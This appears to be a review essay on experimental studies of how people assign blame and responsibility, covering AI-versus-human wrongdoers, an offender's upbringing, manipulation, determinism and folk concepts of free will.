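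Participants mentioned freedom more often than ability when they explained their judgments. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, 50 people read only the version in which the AI system chooses to hack. About 20% of the responses mentioned autonomy and 6% mentioned capability. However, people can be wrong about the reasons for their judgments, and these participants may have seen little need to mention capability because the system had just hacked several bank accounts.

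Knowledge alone probably doesn't explain why people blame machines less. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, a human, a corporation or a robot chooses a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reports that participants agreed the robot literally knew harm would occur. But according to Ladak and colleagues, participants blamed the robot less than the human for the same decision. So people must have thought the robot lacked something else, perhaps freedom or another mental ability.

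Ungless and colleagues also describe work by Lima and colleagues in which people held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish them, but were largely unwilling to grant them independence. These people may still have thought that the systems acted independently, since someone who thinks that an AI system caused harm by acting on its own has a good reason not to give it more independence. The finding therefore doesn't show that people blame agents they consider unfree.

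### Autonomy or mind

Research on teams comes closest to testing the claim that freedom matters and capacity doesn't. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies about mistakes by a two-member team that handles bank loans. The team is either two humans or a human and an AI system, and the story doesn't indicate which member was at fault.

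People assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI system than to one whose teammate was another human. In the second study (602 participants), participants rated the human's responsibility for a serious mistake at an average of 65.6 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 51.4 with a human one (d = 0.71). For a minor mistake, the averages were 65.0 and 53.8. The pattern held in another study even when participants imagined being the human and had no evidence that they had done anything wrong.

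Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people shift responsibility to the human because they think the AI system has less autonomy, not because they think it has less of a mind. Perceived autonomy accounted for the shift in their second study, and mind perception did not account for it in their fourth, which had 601 participants. If autonomy means freedom to act and mind means mental capacity, their conclusion is almost exactly that freedom, rather than capacity, explains the shift.

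There are several reasons to doubt that it is. The researchers tested the two explanations in different studies, so we don't know how autonomy and mind would have compared in the same analysis. They measured responsibility, which need not mean blame. A nonsignificant mediation result also doesn't show that perceived mind had no effect.

Autonomy and mind also don't correspond neatly to freedom and capacity. Mind perception usually includes the capacity to feel, so a measure of it could miss an effect that depends only on understanding or self-control. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that AI systems seem to lack humanlike autonomy. Part of their evidence is that people think AI can't understand the nuances of a situation, which is a lack of mental capacity. If participants also considered this inability when they rated autonomy, capacity may have contributed to the result that seems to rule it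 out.

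## Experiments on how a wrongdoer's character was formed

People tend to assume that a robot's goals come from its programmers. A person's goals have causes too, and she can act freely on desires she never chose to have. Suppose Dana's father was a thief who taught her from early childhood that only fools pay for things. Nobody threatens her at the till, her mind is sound, and she could leave the money where it is, but she didn't choose her upbringing or much of the character it gave her.

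Gill and Cerce (2017), in *He Never Willed to Have the Will He Has*, argue that ordinary people use "free will" to mean both freedom of action and control over how one's character was formed. In the first sense, Dana's will is the mechanism by which she makes choices. In the second, it is a lasting disposition, such as her readiness to steal. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, incompatibilists similarly disagree about whether free will requires being able to act otherwise or being the source of one's actions.

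If a researcher asks only whether Dana has free will, the same person could therefore answer yes, because Dana could have walked away, or no, because her father made her a thief.

### The office bully

Gill and Cerce ran six experiments on "historicist narratives", their term for stories that explain how a wrongdoer came to have a bad character. In a summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Gill writes that the offenses ranged from intellectual arrogance to several murders after a history of torturing animals.

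In an experiment reported in *What do other people think he deserves?* (Gill and Zungu, 2023), participants read about James, an office bully who deliberately humiliates his subordinates. Some also read that James's father had abused him physically and emotionally, which led him to believe that bullying is "the way of the world". All participants then rated how much they blamed James, and several things that might explain a difference in blame between the two groups.

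| Measure | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Blame | I feel moral anger |
| Suffering | James must have cried a lot as a little boy |
| Intentionality | James wants to humiliate others |
| Freedom of action | James could choose to stop bullying |
| Control of self-formation | James had free will in terms of initially becoming a bully |

Life stories lowered blame in all six experiments but did not change perceived freedom of action. Alam and Gill report that participants strongly believed James could refrain from bullying, and that knowing about his father did not change this belief. Life stories instead made wrongdoers seem to have had less control over forming their own character, and this accounted for the lower blame. Biological explanations, such as the report of brain damage in the murderer Robert Harris, by contrast lowered blame by making the offender seem less free to act.

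Pity for James does not seem to explain why people blamed him less. Ratings of his suffering were unrelated to blame. Blame also fell in another experiment that replaced the abusive father with over-indulgent parents, who had made James arrogant and disrespectful, and few people would pity a spoiled child.

The stories also removed participants' desire to make offenders suffer, for instance by destroying their property or humiliating them in public. Participants were just as keen as before to nonviolently pressure or encourage offenders to become better people.

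The mediation result is somewhat stronger evidence than usual. If people who were less angry at James had rated him as having less control on every question, they would also have rated him less free to stop bullying, and they didn't. However, the question about self-formation is very close to what participants read in the story. Someone who has just read that James's father turned him into a bully will probably deny that James freely became one, whatever their real reason for blaming him less.

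Gill and Zungu define "blame" as a negative emotional response, such as anger, contempt or disgust, toward somebody who has violated a norm. A person could become less angry at James and still judge that he deserves just as much criticism, so the experiments are more direct evidence about anger than about blame as a judgment.

### Arguing about a murderer's childhood

Gill and Zungu repeated the test with 520 psychology students in 192 small groups. Every group heard how Harris had brutally murdered two teenage boys, and most also heard how a horrific childhood had deformed his character. Each group then discussed for ten minutes how blameworthy he was.

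One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers. In some groups that had heard the life story, she stayed neutral. In others, she argued either that they should ignore his childhood because it hadn't forced him to kill, or that they should give it great weight because he had little chance of turning out differently. Afterwards, the students gave their opinions in private. The table shows, in standard deviations, how these opinions differed from those of students who heard only about the murders.

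| Groups that heard the life story | Outrage | Compassion | Freedom of action | Control of self-formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confederate neutral | −0.48 | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.42 |
| "Ignore his childhood" | −0.44 | 0.73 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| "Give it great weight" | −0.72 | 1.06 | −0.28 | −0.52 |

With a neutral confederate, the results matched those of Gill and Cerce. Outrage fell by about half a standard deviation (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.68), and lower perceived control of self-formation accounted for this. Perceived freedom of action hardly changed. The published figure is −0.07, but the other comparisons imply that it should be positive. With either sign, the confidence interval rules out a change of more than about 0.27.

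The second row is a problem for Gill and Cerce's explanation. The confederate led students to credit Harris with almost as much control over what he became as they would have without the life story, but their outrage stayed nearly as low as in the neutral groups. If outrage had fallen in proportion to perceived control of self-formation, it would have dropped by only about 0.11 standard deviations instead of 0.44. Freedom of action can't explain the drop either, since it was slightly higher in these groups. Chance may explain part of it, because the true drop in perceived control of self-formation could have been as large as 0.31. But the life story probably also reduced outrage in some other way, perhaps through compassion, which was as high as in the neutral groups.

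In the third row, perceived freedom of action did fall, and this accounted for the extra drop in outrage. So life stories sometimes reduce perceived freedom of action. Gill and Zungu think it is reasonable for people to draw this conclusion when someone pushes them to consider it, because it is hard to see what would lead a person to choose against their own deformed character. Gill and Cerce suggest that ordinary people may believe consciousness gives them a special power to transcend causes. A more modest explanation is that everybody has resisted a strong inclination at some time, and people think Harris could have done the same.

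### Life stories that people ignore

Many earlier studies found that people ignored an offender's unhappy childhood or gave it little weight. Gill and Zungu cite a mock-jury study by Stevenson, Bottoms and Diamond in which jurors most often responded to evidence of child abuse by saying they should disregard it. One juror argued that "not every abused person ends up killing someone".

Gill and Cerce reply that those studies emphasized how much the offender had suffered, and that a story lowers blame only if it explains how he became the person he is. The spoiled version of James supports this, because it explains his character without much suffering. But researchers could use the same reply to dismiss almost any failed experiment, by saying afterwards that the story didn't explain enough. A better test would describe the same abuse to everyone and vary only whether it accounts for the bullying.

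Even a story that explains someone's character may not reduce blame. Gill and Zungu describe work by Gill and Pizzuto on a violent offender whose father had taught him that being a man required violence. White participants who blamed Black people for racial disparities in matters such as education and crime blamed a White offender less because of this story, but ignored it when the offender was Black.

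Some people seem to assume a formative history without hearing one. To measure this, Gill, Andreychik and Getty (2021), in *Those who ignore the past are doomed…to be heartless*, asked participants to rate, for example, how far life history was a major factor in why Sarah, who calls her children worthless, had become such a cruel mother. Those who generally gave more weight to life history were less prone to blame, apparently because they rejected the idea that people freely create their own moral character. In one study, they were also less harsh toward an irresponsible peer whom they met in person.

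These studies are correlational, so they can't establish that such beliefs reduce blame, but they do suggest that people distinguish between the two senses of free will. Among 151 students in the first study, belief in the power of life history was almost unrelated to belief that people can control their behavior (correlation .06).

### A third influence on blame

Alam and Gill include control of self-formation in a general model of blame. In their model, people first notice that something is wrong and may then blame somebody at once or think further. If they think further, they may consider:

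- how severe the offense was
- whether it was intentional, and for what reasons
- how free the person was to act otherwise
- how far she created her own character
- whether the act reflects a bad disposition
- how easily she could have prevented the harm

Mental capacity is not a separate item on this list. Alam and Gill discuss low IQ and brain damage under freedom of action, as things that limit what a person can choose to do. Their model is therefore close to the view that capacity affects blame by changing perceived freedom. But they treat control of self-formation as a separate influence, which can lower blame even when perceived freedom of action stays the same.

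Asking only whether blame depends on freedom of action or mental capacity therefore leaves out how the wrongdoer's character was formed. The equation for the till cases has terms only for freedom of action and mental capacity. If Dana is the daughter of a thief, both terms are still 1, so the equation predicts as much blame as in the original free case. But if people respond to her as they did to James, they will blame her less.

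Someone could defend the claim that blame depends on freedom by counting control over how one's character formed as a kind of freedom. The life stories would then support the claim, but it would cover more than whether Dana could have left the money in the till.

The evidence that James seemed normally free is stronger than the evidence that his mental capacity seemed normal. Nothing in his story suggests illness or low intelligence, and people who think he could stop bullying presumably think he has enough self-control. But mental capacity also includes understanding, and a man who grew up believing that bullying is the way of the world may not fully understand what is wrong with it.

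Gill and Zungu describe work by Gill and Thalla that makes this a serious possibility. Life stories lowered blame less when offenders told them themselves, because people expected someone who understood his past to understand better why his conduct was wrong. Part of the usual effect may therefore come from seeing the offender as morally ignorant. But a morally ignorant offender may still have the ability to understand, and lack only insight that he could acquire.

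### Desires that somebody else implants

In philosophers' thought experiments, a manipulator can change what someone wants in a moment, whereas childhood shapes character over years. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments, each with 480 participants, that tested which features of a manipulator make the manipulated person seem less responsible.

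One experiment used six stories with the same structure. In one, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he deliberately knocks over the table and kills a man named Cedric, just as the tourist planned. In a comparison version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric to avoid being scalded. He means to kill Cedric in both versions. Across the six stories, however, participants rated the killer's free will at an average of 2.64 out of 7 when there was a manipulator and 5.62 when there wasn't. Their blame ratings averaged 3.38 with a manipulator and 5.55 without one.

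The other experiments added features of the manipulator one at a time. It made no significant difference whether the tourist was a human instead of an animal or object, whether he dropped the nut on purpose, or whether he foresaw that the businessman would jump up. However, the businessman did not mean to kill Cedric in any of those three experiments, and his responsibility ratings were already fairly low, which left less room for the tourist to lower them.

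The next three features did matter. The table gives average ratings of the second person, such as the businessman, when he intends the death.

| Feature added to the manipulator | Free will: without, with | Blame: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Intends the second person's action | 5.81, 5.34 | 5.72, 5.31 |
| Also intends the death | 5.43, 4.72 | 5.23, 4.68 |
| Also bypasses the person's normal reasoning | 5.23, 2.78 | 5.30, 3.61 |

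Bypassing means interfering with how the person would normally reason and form desires, for example with a drug or a subliminal signal. In the scenario without bypassing, the tourist gets his way by spilling hot coffee and letting the businessman decide what to do. Bypassing had by far the largest effects: d was about 1.3 for free will and 0.9 for blame (calculated from the published statistics).

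The smaller effects may not come from manipulation. People also held the tourist less responsible when the businessman meant to kill Cedric, although the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. Perhaps people divide responsibility among everyone who intends the same thing. Only bypassing reduced the manipulated person's responsibility significantly more than that person's intentions reduced the manipulator's responsibility.

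These results seem to conflict with the experiments on James. Neither man chose the desire he acts on, yet the businessman seems to lose most of his free will while James seems as free as ever to stop. One reason could be that participants rated whether the businessman "exercised free will" in causing the death, which doesn't separate freedom of action from control of self-formation. Another could be that a drug that makes someone desperate to kill may seem impossible to resist. It may also seem to impair his reasoning temporarily, in which case mental capacity could be involved too.

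Judgments of responsibility also depend on who or what changed the person's desires. Murray and Lombrozo cite a study by Feltz in which a brain tumor reduced judged responsibility less than a deliberate manipulator did. They also cite a study by Sripada in which people judged a man less responsible for a killing if an evil scientist had manipulated him, apparently because the act did not reflect who he really was and the scientist had distorted his information.

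Taylor and Maranges (2020) note in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* that some philosophers use ordinary reactions like these to help decide whether responsibility depends on a person's history. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how someone acquired his values is largely irrelevant to his responsibility. On this view, the thought experiments are confusing because manipulation clearly wrongs the person and may raise doubts about whether he is still the same person. Participants could have excused the businessman for either reason. To isolate the effect of the desire's origin, researchers could tell participants that he was still himself and could easily have resisted the urge, and see whether they blame him less than a man whose murderous desire was his own.

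## Scenarios in which the person could not have done otherwise

If determinism is true, nobody's desires ultimately start with them. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could deserve blame in such a world, and both sides have claimed that common sense supports them. The experiments on this dispute also test whether blame requires freedom at all. In most of them, the person in the story could not have done otherwise, yet nobody threatens him and he seems to have an ordinary adult mind.

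If participants blame someone who had no alternative, they may still think he acted freely, in which case blame could depend on perceived freedom. Or they may blame him even though they think he did not act freely. Researchers have to ask about freedom as well as blame to tell which is true.

### Robbing a bank in a determined world

In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) told students about a future supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before a man named Jeremy is born, it deduces that he will rob a certain bank at 6 p.m. on a certain day in 2195, and he does. In other versions, Jeremy saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. The researchers avoided the word "determinism" because many students thought it meant having no free will. Most students said such a computer was impossible, so the researchers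 asked them to suppose it existed. Asking people to suppose this is different from giving them arguments meant to weaken their own belief in free will.

Each student read one version and answered one yes-or-no question about Jeremy. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

| | Robs the bank | Saves the child | Goes jogging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted of his own free will | 76 | 68 | 79 |
| Could have chosen not to | 67 | 38 | 43 |
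| Deserves blame (robbery) or praise (rescue) | 83 | 88 | – |

In every version, most students thought that Jeremy acted freely. But when he saved the child or went jogging, most of the students asked about alternatives thought that he could not have chosen otherwise. So some people seem to think an act can be free without an alternative. However, the robbery is the only version that involves blame, and most students thought that he could have chosen otherwise in that case. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may require the ability to do otherwise for blame but not for praise.

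A second story makes the causes more obvious. Fred and Barney are identical twins in a world where genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred, and the kindly Kindersons adopt Barney. Each twin later finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it, but each would have done the opposite if he had grown up in the other family. Again, 76% of students thought both twins acted of their own free will, but only 60% thought Fred deserved blame. The results resemble those for James, the office bully whose father explained his character, who also received less blame but was not seen as less free.

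The groups are too small to make much of this difference. Only 18 students answered the question about blaming Jeremy, so the confidence interval runs from about 61% to 94% for him, compared with about 44% to 74% for Fred. A more serious problem is that nobody read a version in which Jeremy's actions were not determined. Most students blamed Jeremy, but they might have blamed him far more in that version, and a yes-or-no question would hardly show it.

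### Abstract questions and vivid crimes

Nichols and Knobe (2007) made such a comparison in one experiment in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*. They described two universes to students. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including a man's decision to have french fries for lunch. Universe B is the same except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. More than 90% of students thought that Universe B was more like ours. Different groups then answered different questions about Universe A.

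| Question about Universe A | Yes |
|---|---|
| Can a person be fully morally responsible for their actions? | 14% |
| Bill stabs his wife and children to death to be with his secretary. Can he be fully morally responsible? | 50% |
| Bill plans a fire that kills his wife and three children, for the same reason. Is he fully morally responsible? | 72% |

Nichols and Knobe suspected that the murders made students angry and that the anger made them less willing to excuse Bill. To test this, they compared judgments of a man who stalks and rapes a stranger with judgments of a man who cheats on his taxes. When the story took place in Universe A, a clear majority said the rapist could be fully responsible, but most said the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most said either man could be.

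*Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility* (Figdor and Phelan, 2015) describes the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's objection to the emotional explanation. He thinks that concreteness matters in itself. The rape story is more specific than the tax story, and college students probably have only a vague idea of how people cheat on their taxes.

Whichever explanation is right, the tax cheat case is good evidence that determinism can reduce judged responsibility, because he does the same thing in both universes and only the causes of his decision differ. But Nichols and Knobe did not ask how free he was, and they asked only about "full" responsibility. Someone who denies that a man is fully responsible may still blame him a good deal.

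Nichols and Knobe lean toward the view that people hold a theory on which determinism rules out responsibility, but that strong emotion stops them from applying it properly. They also consider the possibility that people normally judge responsibility through their emotional reactions. The answers about Bill are more useful for predicting blame than the answers to the abstract question, because people ordinarily blame particular individuals for particular acts, often while angry.

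### Determinism and bypassing

Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, give another reason to distrust the abstract answers. They argue that many people who deny responsibility in a universe like A mistakenly think determinism means that a person's thoughts, wishes and decisions don't affect what she does, an idea known as bypassing.

If determinism is true, earlier events cause Dana to decide to take the $200, and her decision causes her to take it. If she had decided to leave the money in the till, she would have left it there. If her decisions are instead bypassed, she takes the money whatever she decides. She would then be like the akratic human in the experiments on souls and robots, whose thoughts could not control his actions. People who think determinism involves bypassing might excuse her because they think her mind cannot control her conduct,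 which is closer to a lack of mental capacity than to a lack of alternatives.

Murray and Nahmias support their view with mediation analysis, treating belief in bypassing as the link between reading about determinism and denying responsibility. As with other mediation analyses, the causal order could be reversed. People might first decide that nobody in Universe A is responsible and then conclude that decisions make no difference there. People who agree that decisions "make no difference" might also mean only that the past had already settled what the person would decide.

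Figdor and Phelan's first study offers some independent support for the bypassing explanation. Participants read that scientists would soon figure out exactly what causes our decisions, or those of humanlike beings on another planet. In one version, neuroscientists explained decisions by chemical reactions and neural processes. In the other, psychologists explained them by thoughts, desires and plans. Among the 147 people who passed the comprehension checks, average ratings of free will, responsibility and blame were below the midpoint of the scale for neuroscience and well above it for psychology, even though decisions had causes that scientists could identify in both versions. People seem less troubled that decisions have causes when those causes include the person's own thoughts. However, Figdor and Phelan point out that participants may have taken neuroscientists more seriously as scientists.

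The dispute continues. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism*, a 2025 post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, objects to the idea that researchers should keep revising their materials until participants give answers that philosophers find more acceptable.

### Reading indeterminism into the story

People who say that a determined person is free may also have misunderstood the story. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* notes that most people are indeterminists before they learn any philosophical theory, and often find descriptions of determinism implausible. They might call Jeremy free because they do not really accept that his actions are determined.

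In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017) gave participants a story from earlier work by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter. In the story, neuroscientists can predict every decision with 100% accuracy from brain activity that occurs before the person is aware of deciding, and they correctly predict how a woman named Jill will vote. In a comparison version, they alter her brain activity to make her vote for someone else. 94% of participants said Jill chose freely when the neuroscientists only predicted her vote, and none said so when the neuroscientists manipulated it.

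Rose and colleagues found that, of those who called Jill's predicted vote free, 69% said she could have voted for another candidate even after the brain activity had occurred, and 84% said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice. If the prediction is infallible, she could have done neither. In the manipulation version, the figures were 12% and 21%.

A compatibilist could reply that "could" is ambiguous. Participants may have meant only that Jill would have voted differently if she had wanted to, which is true even under determinism. Another experiment makes this reply less convincing. It used a simpler story in which scientists predict which hand Jill will use to press a button. Participants tended to agree that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the other hand (5.23 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.12 when scientists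 manipulated her).

But an earlier experiment with the button story fits less well. In that experiment, 97% of participants said that Jill chose freely, but only 24% of those people thought she could still have used her other hand after the brain activity. This suggests that most of them called her choice free while accepting that it was already settled. Yet 62% said that she could have changed her mind even later, when she became aware of her choice. Many participants evidently had no consistent view of what Jill could do, and their answers depended on how the researchers asked the question.

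The stories in these experiments described perfect prediction rather than stating that determinism is true, and none of the experiments measured blame. Rose and colleagues only assume that people would misread stories about determinism in the same way. The results are still a good reason to check whether participants accept that the person's actions are determined before drawing conclusions from how much they blame him.

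### A killer with a chip in his brain

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible without having had any alternative. His examples remove the alternatives without changing how the person reaches his decision. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility*, used a story of this type:

1. Scientists secretly have a chip implanted in Martin's brain, which lets them monitor his thoughts and change his decisions.
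2. Martin is considering whether to kill his friend Adam, who is having an affair with Martin's wife.
3. The scientists agree to let Martin decide for himself. If he decides not to kill Adam, they will use the chip to change his mind.
4. Martin decides to kill Adam, and does so.
5. The scientists never have to interfere.

Martin was going to kill Adam whatever he first decided. But the chip had no effect on what he did, since he would have reasoned and acted exactly the same way without it.

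Other participants read about Bill, who lives in a universe like Universe A and kills his wife and three children with a bomb so that he can be with his secretary. Neither man has an alternative, but earlier events completely cause Bill's decision, whereas Martin's seems to start with him. The researchers were most interested in this difference.

The survey covered 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. The table leaves out those who failed a comprehension question. The figures for control, blame and punishment are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

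| | Martin (chip) | Bill (determinism) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 82% | 47% |
| Control | 5.00 | 3.31 |
| Blame | 5.90 | 4.67 |
| Punishment | 5.99 | 5.04 |

The answers about Martin suggest that perceived freedom does not require a real alternative. But participants might have thought Martin had one, since he could at least have decided to spare Adam before the scientists changed his mind. The researchers did not ask participants whether Martin could have done otherwise. They cite an earlier study by Miller and Feltz in which people held someone responsible while acknowledging that he could not have done otherwise.

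Bill's case is a better test of whether people blame someone they think is unfree. Slightly more than half the participants said he did not act freely, but average blame was still above the midpoint. Misreading the story probably does not explain this, because the researchers excluded people who denied that earlier events had brought about the murder and that it had to happen.

Determinism also seems to have reduced blame. Readers blamed Bill 1.2 points less than Martin, or about 0.6 standard deviations, even though Bill killed four people and Martin killed one. The comparison is imperfect because the stories also differ in length and motive. The researchers also excluded 31% of those who read about Bill but only about one in eight of those who read about Martin, but the difference remained significant when they included everyone.

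#### Differences between regions

The difference between judgments of Martin and Bill depended on where participants lived. Participants at the Asian sites saw Martin as less free and less in control than participants elsewhere did. They also blamed him less, by 0.3 points compared with Europe, 0.7 with the Middle East and 0.9 with the Americas. They blamed Bill 0.8 points more than Europeans did and 1.0 more than people in the Middle East did, but they did not see him as any freer or more in control. As a result, participants in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia blamed the two killers about equally.

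Hannikainen and colleagues also tested whether perceived control explained why people held Martin more responsible than Bill, measuring responsibility with a single score that combined blame and punishment. Perceived control explained 41% of the difference in Europe, 52% in the Americas, 66% in the Middle East and none in Asia. The researchers suggest that people in Asia pay more attention to how situations affect behavior, so both killers seem to them to be under outside pressure. But they did not measure this tendency, and they acknowledge that other cultural differences could explain the result.

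Participants also took a short test with questions that have tempting wrong answers. Those who did better were less likely to say that Bill acted freely, and they blamed him slightly less (correlation −.12), but they did not blame Martin less. This is consistent with Nichols and Knobe's idea that people who blame a murderer whose actions were causally determined are partly reacting before they think, but the correlation is weak.

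### Blame for what someone cannot avoid

In *Compatibilism Can Be Natural*, Turri objected that earlier studies had used long, strange stories, often about terrible crimes. He ran six experiments on everyday situations, with 909 people in total. In one story, a man has promised to deliver a package by 4 p.m., but traffic makes it physically impossible for him to arrive on time. In another, a woman is evaluating an employee who has done excellent work, but the current condition of her brain makes it impossible for her to give a positive evaluation. In the comparison versions, traffic or brain chemistry guarantees that the person can do it.

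Participants rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. The "could" column shows how strongly they agreed that the person in the impossible version could still deliver on time or give a positive evaluation.

| Experiment and statement | Could | Agreement: impossible | Agreement: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has a moral responsibility to do it | 1.96 | 5.25 | 5.71 |
| 2. Is morally responsible for the result | 2.21 | 4.80 | 5.56 |
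| 3. Is to blame for the result | 1.87 | 4.11 | 5.55 |
| 4. Is to blame (more about her attitude) | 3.06 | 4.78 | – |
| 5. Deserves blame | 2.61 | 4.85 | – |
| 6. Should suffer some consequences | 2.57 | 4.68 | – |

Turri concludes that people can hold someone responsible for an outcome she could not avoid. The results support this, although participants in Experiment 3 were neutral about blame on average. The last three experiments used only the evaluation story, and Turri added either that the woman would endorse her negative evaluation on reflection or that she would not. Average blame was above the midpoint in both versions. Woolfolk and colleagues, by contrast, found that a man's attitude to a forced killing made a clear difference.

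The same experiments are also evidence that freedom matters. In Experiment 3, inability reduced blame by 1.44 points (d = 0.86), a large effect, and it reduced blame more than either kind of responsibility. People also blamed the woman in Experiments 4 to 6, but those experiments had no version in which she could give a positive evaluation, so they don't measure how much her inability reduced blame.

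Participants may also have blamed the driver for something he could have avoided earlier, such as setting off late. In the path model, this would be an ordinary case of failing to prevent an unintended harm. Turri replies that if people thought responsibility required ability, it would be misleading to ask about ability at one time and responsibility at another. He adds that the results would still show that people hold someone responsible for something he cannot now avoid. But if participants blame the driver for leaving late, they blame him for something he was free not to do.

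The evaluation story produced similar results and is harder to explain in this way. But people may think a woman who cannot praise excellent work is spiteful or prejudiced, as when somebody "can't bring herself" to be fair. They might see her inability as a fault in her character rather than an excuse. Turri did not ask whether participants thought she acted freely, so we cannot tell from his experiments whether they blamed her despite thinking she was unfree.

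### Rating freedom and responsibility separately

In *Responsibility Without Freedom*, Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019) found a case where the same factor made a person seem less free but more responsible, which should not happen if perceived freedom determines responsibility. They wrote eight short stories about a man named Matthias who chooses a pen or signs one of two job contracts, either spontaneously or after careful thought. Of 133 participants, one group rated freedom from 0 to 100 and another rated responsibility.

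Averaged across the stories, the published figures for freedom fell from 72 to 64 when the person thought carefully, while those for responsibility rose from 72 to 88. Perhaps people think that someone who weighs the reasons is bound by them, and so is less free than someone who picks on impulse.

This is clear evidence that the two ratings can move in opposite directions, but it has little to do with blame, since Matthias does nothing wrong. The researchers asked how responsible his actions were, and "responsible" can mean careful or sensible. Signing a contract after careful thought is certainly more responsible in that sense than signing on impulse. But his responsibility rating was also about 92 when he pondered which of two identical pens to use, and it is hard to call that sensible.

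Figdor and Phelan asked more directly whether people can be responsible without free will. In their last four studies, participants read that neuroscientists would soon find the complete causes of our decisions in the brain, but would never predict those decisions better than they can now. Participants then answered one yes-or-no question about free will and one about moral responsibility, except in Study 2, where separate groups answered the two questions.

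| Study | Question about responsibility | Example in the text | Have free will | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Should we be held responsible? | Eating a banana | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | Should we be held responsible? | Eating a banana | 65% | 76% |
| 4 | Are we responsible? | Eating a banana | 61% | 65% |
| 5 | Are we responsible? | Cheating at poker | 63% | 73% |

The largest gap between answers about responsibility and free will comes from the weakest question, which asks whether we should hold people responsible. Someone might say that we should because it keeps people honest, even if nobody really is responsible. When Figdor and Phelan removed "should" in Study 4, there was no reliable difference between the answers. The difference returned in Study 5, which replaced the banana scenario with a minor wrong. At least 10% of participants in that study must have said that we are responsible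 but lack free will.

The order of the questions also affected answers about free will. In Study 3, 56% said yes to free will when that question came first, and 73% did when the question about responsibility came first. The share who said yes to responsibility barely changed (77% and 75%). Some people who had just said that we are responsible may have felt that they also had to say we are free, which would suggest that they saw a connection between the two.

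Figdor and Phelan propose that a judgment of responsibility identifies who or what caused something, while a judgment of free will explains why it happened. On this view, a person can be responsible for something without having done it freely, although they must have done it for it to count as done freely. This proposal fits causal responsibility better than it fits blame.

### How much people blame someone they think is unfree

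There is stronger evidence that people can see someone as free when that person has no real alternatives than that they blame someone they see as unfree. Large majorities judged Jeremy, Martin and the predicted Jill to be free, although some participants may have imagined alternatives that the stories ruled out. Vierkant and colleagues and Figdor and Phelan show that judgments of responsibility and freedom can differ, but they did not ask about blame for a particular wrong. The remaining evidence that people blame someone they see as unfree is the case of Bill, whom participants rated for both freedom and blame.

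Bill's average blame of 4.67 combines people who thought he acted freely with people who did not. The difference in average blame between these groups can be estimated from the published statistics. The correlation between calling Bill free and blaming him was .46. Multiplying this by the standard deviation of blame (2.41) and dividing by that of the yes-or-no freedom answers (0.50) gives a difference of about 2.2 points. The same calculation for Martin gives 1.7.

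| Estimated average blame (1 to 7) | Said he acted freely | Said he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Bill | 5.8 | 3.6 |

People who thought that the killer was unfree blamed him much less, as we would expect if freedom matters to blame. But they still rated his blame far above the minimum of 1, which suggests that many people do not treat acting freely as a strict requirement for blame. The yes-or-no question may exaggerate this, because people who thought that Bill was only slightly free had to choose one answer or the other. If they chose "no", some of the blame in the right-hand column may reflect the little freedom they still saw in him.

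## Surveys and experiments on general belief in free will

People who read about Bill rated how free he was. Other researchers ask people whether humans in general have free will, and test whether those who think so blame wrongdoers more. Because a person's general belief stays the same whichever wrongdoer they are judging, a link between this belief and blame would be only indirect evidence that people blame somebody more for acting freely. The link is also hard to interpret without knowing what people mean by "free will".

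### What people mean by free will

In 2010, Monroe and Malle asked participants to report "what you think it means to have free will". According to Monroe and colleagues, participants mostly described being able to make a choice while reasonably free of coercion. In a 2011 study by Stillman, Baumeister and Mele, people describing things they had done of their own free will wrote about pursuing goals, making choices and resisting temptation.

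In *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, a systematic review, Lam and Yeung (2025) screened 1,384 records and kept 18 articles, which reported 36 studies with 10,176 participants. They compared the results with two models from Monroe and Malle. In the psychological model, free will means choosing what you want without internal or external constraints. In the metaphysical model, it also requires a soul whose choices have no prior cause. Lam and Yeung found that ordinary people mainly think of free will as choosing according to one's goals and desires, without coercion and with few constraints, which partly supports the psychological model. The findings on consciousness, souls and determinism were inconclusive. The main conclusion applies best to educated Americans, since it is unclear how far it generalizes to other cultures.

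People who are asked to define free will may leave out whatever they take for granted. For example, most of those who said that Jill voted freely, despite the scientists' perfect prediction, also thought she could have voted for someone else, but they might not have mentioned this in a definition. The open-ended answers are therefore better evidence that the ordinary concept includes choice and lack of constraint than that it includes nothing else.

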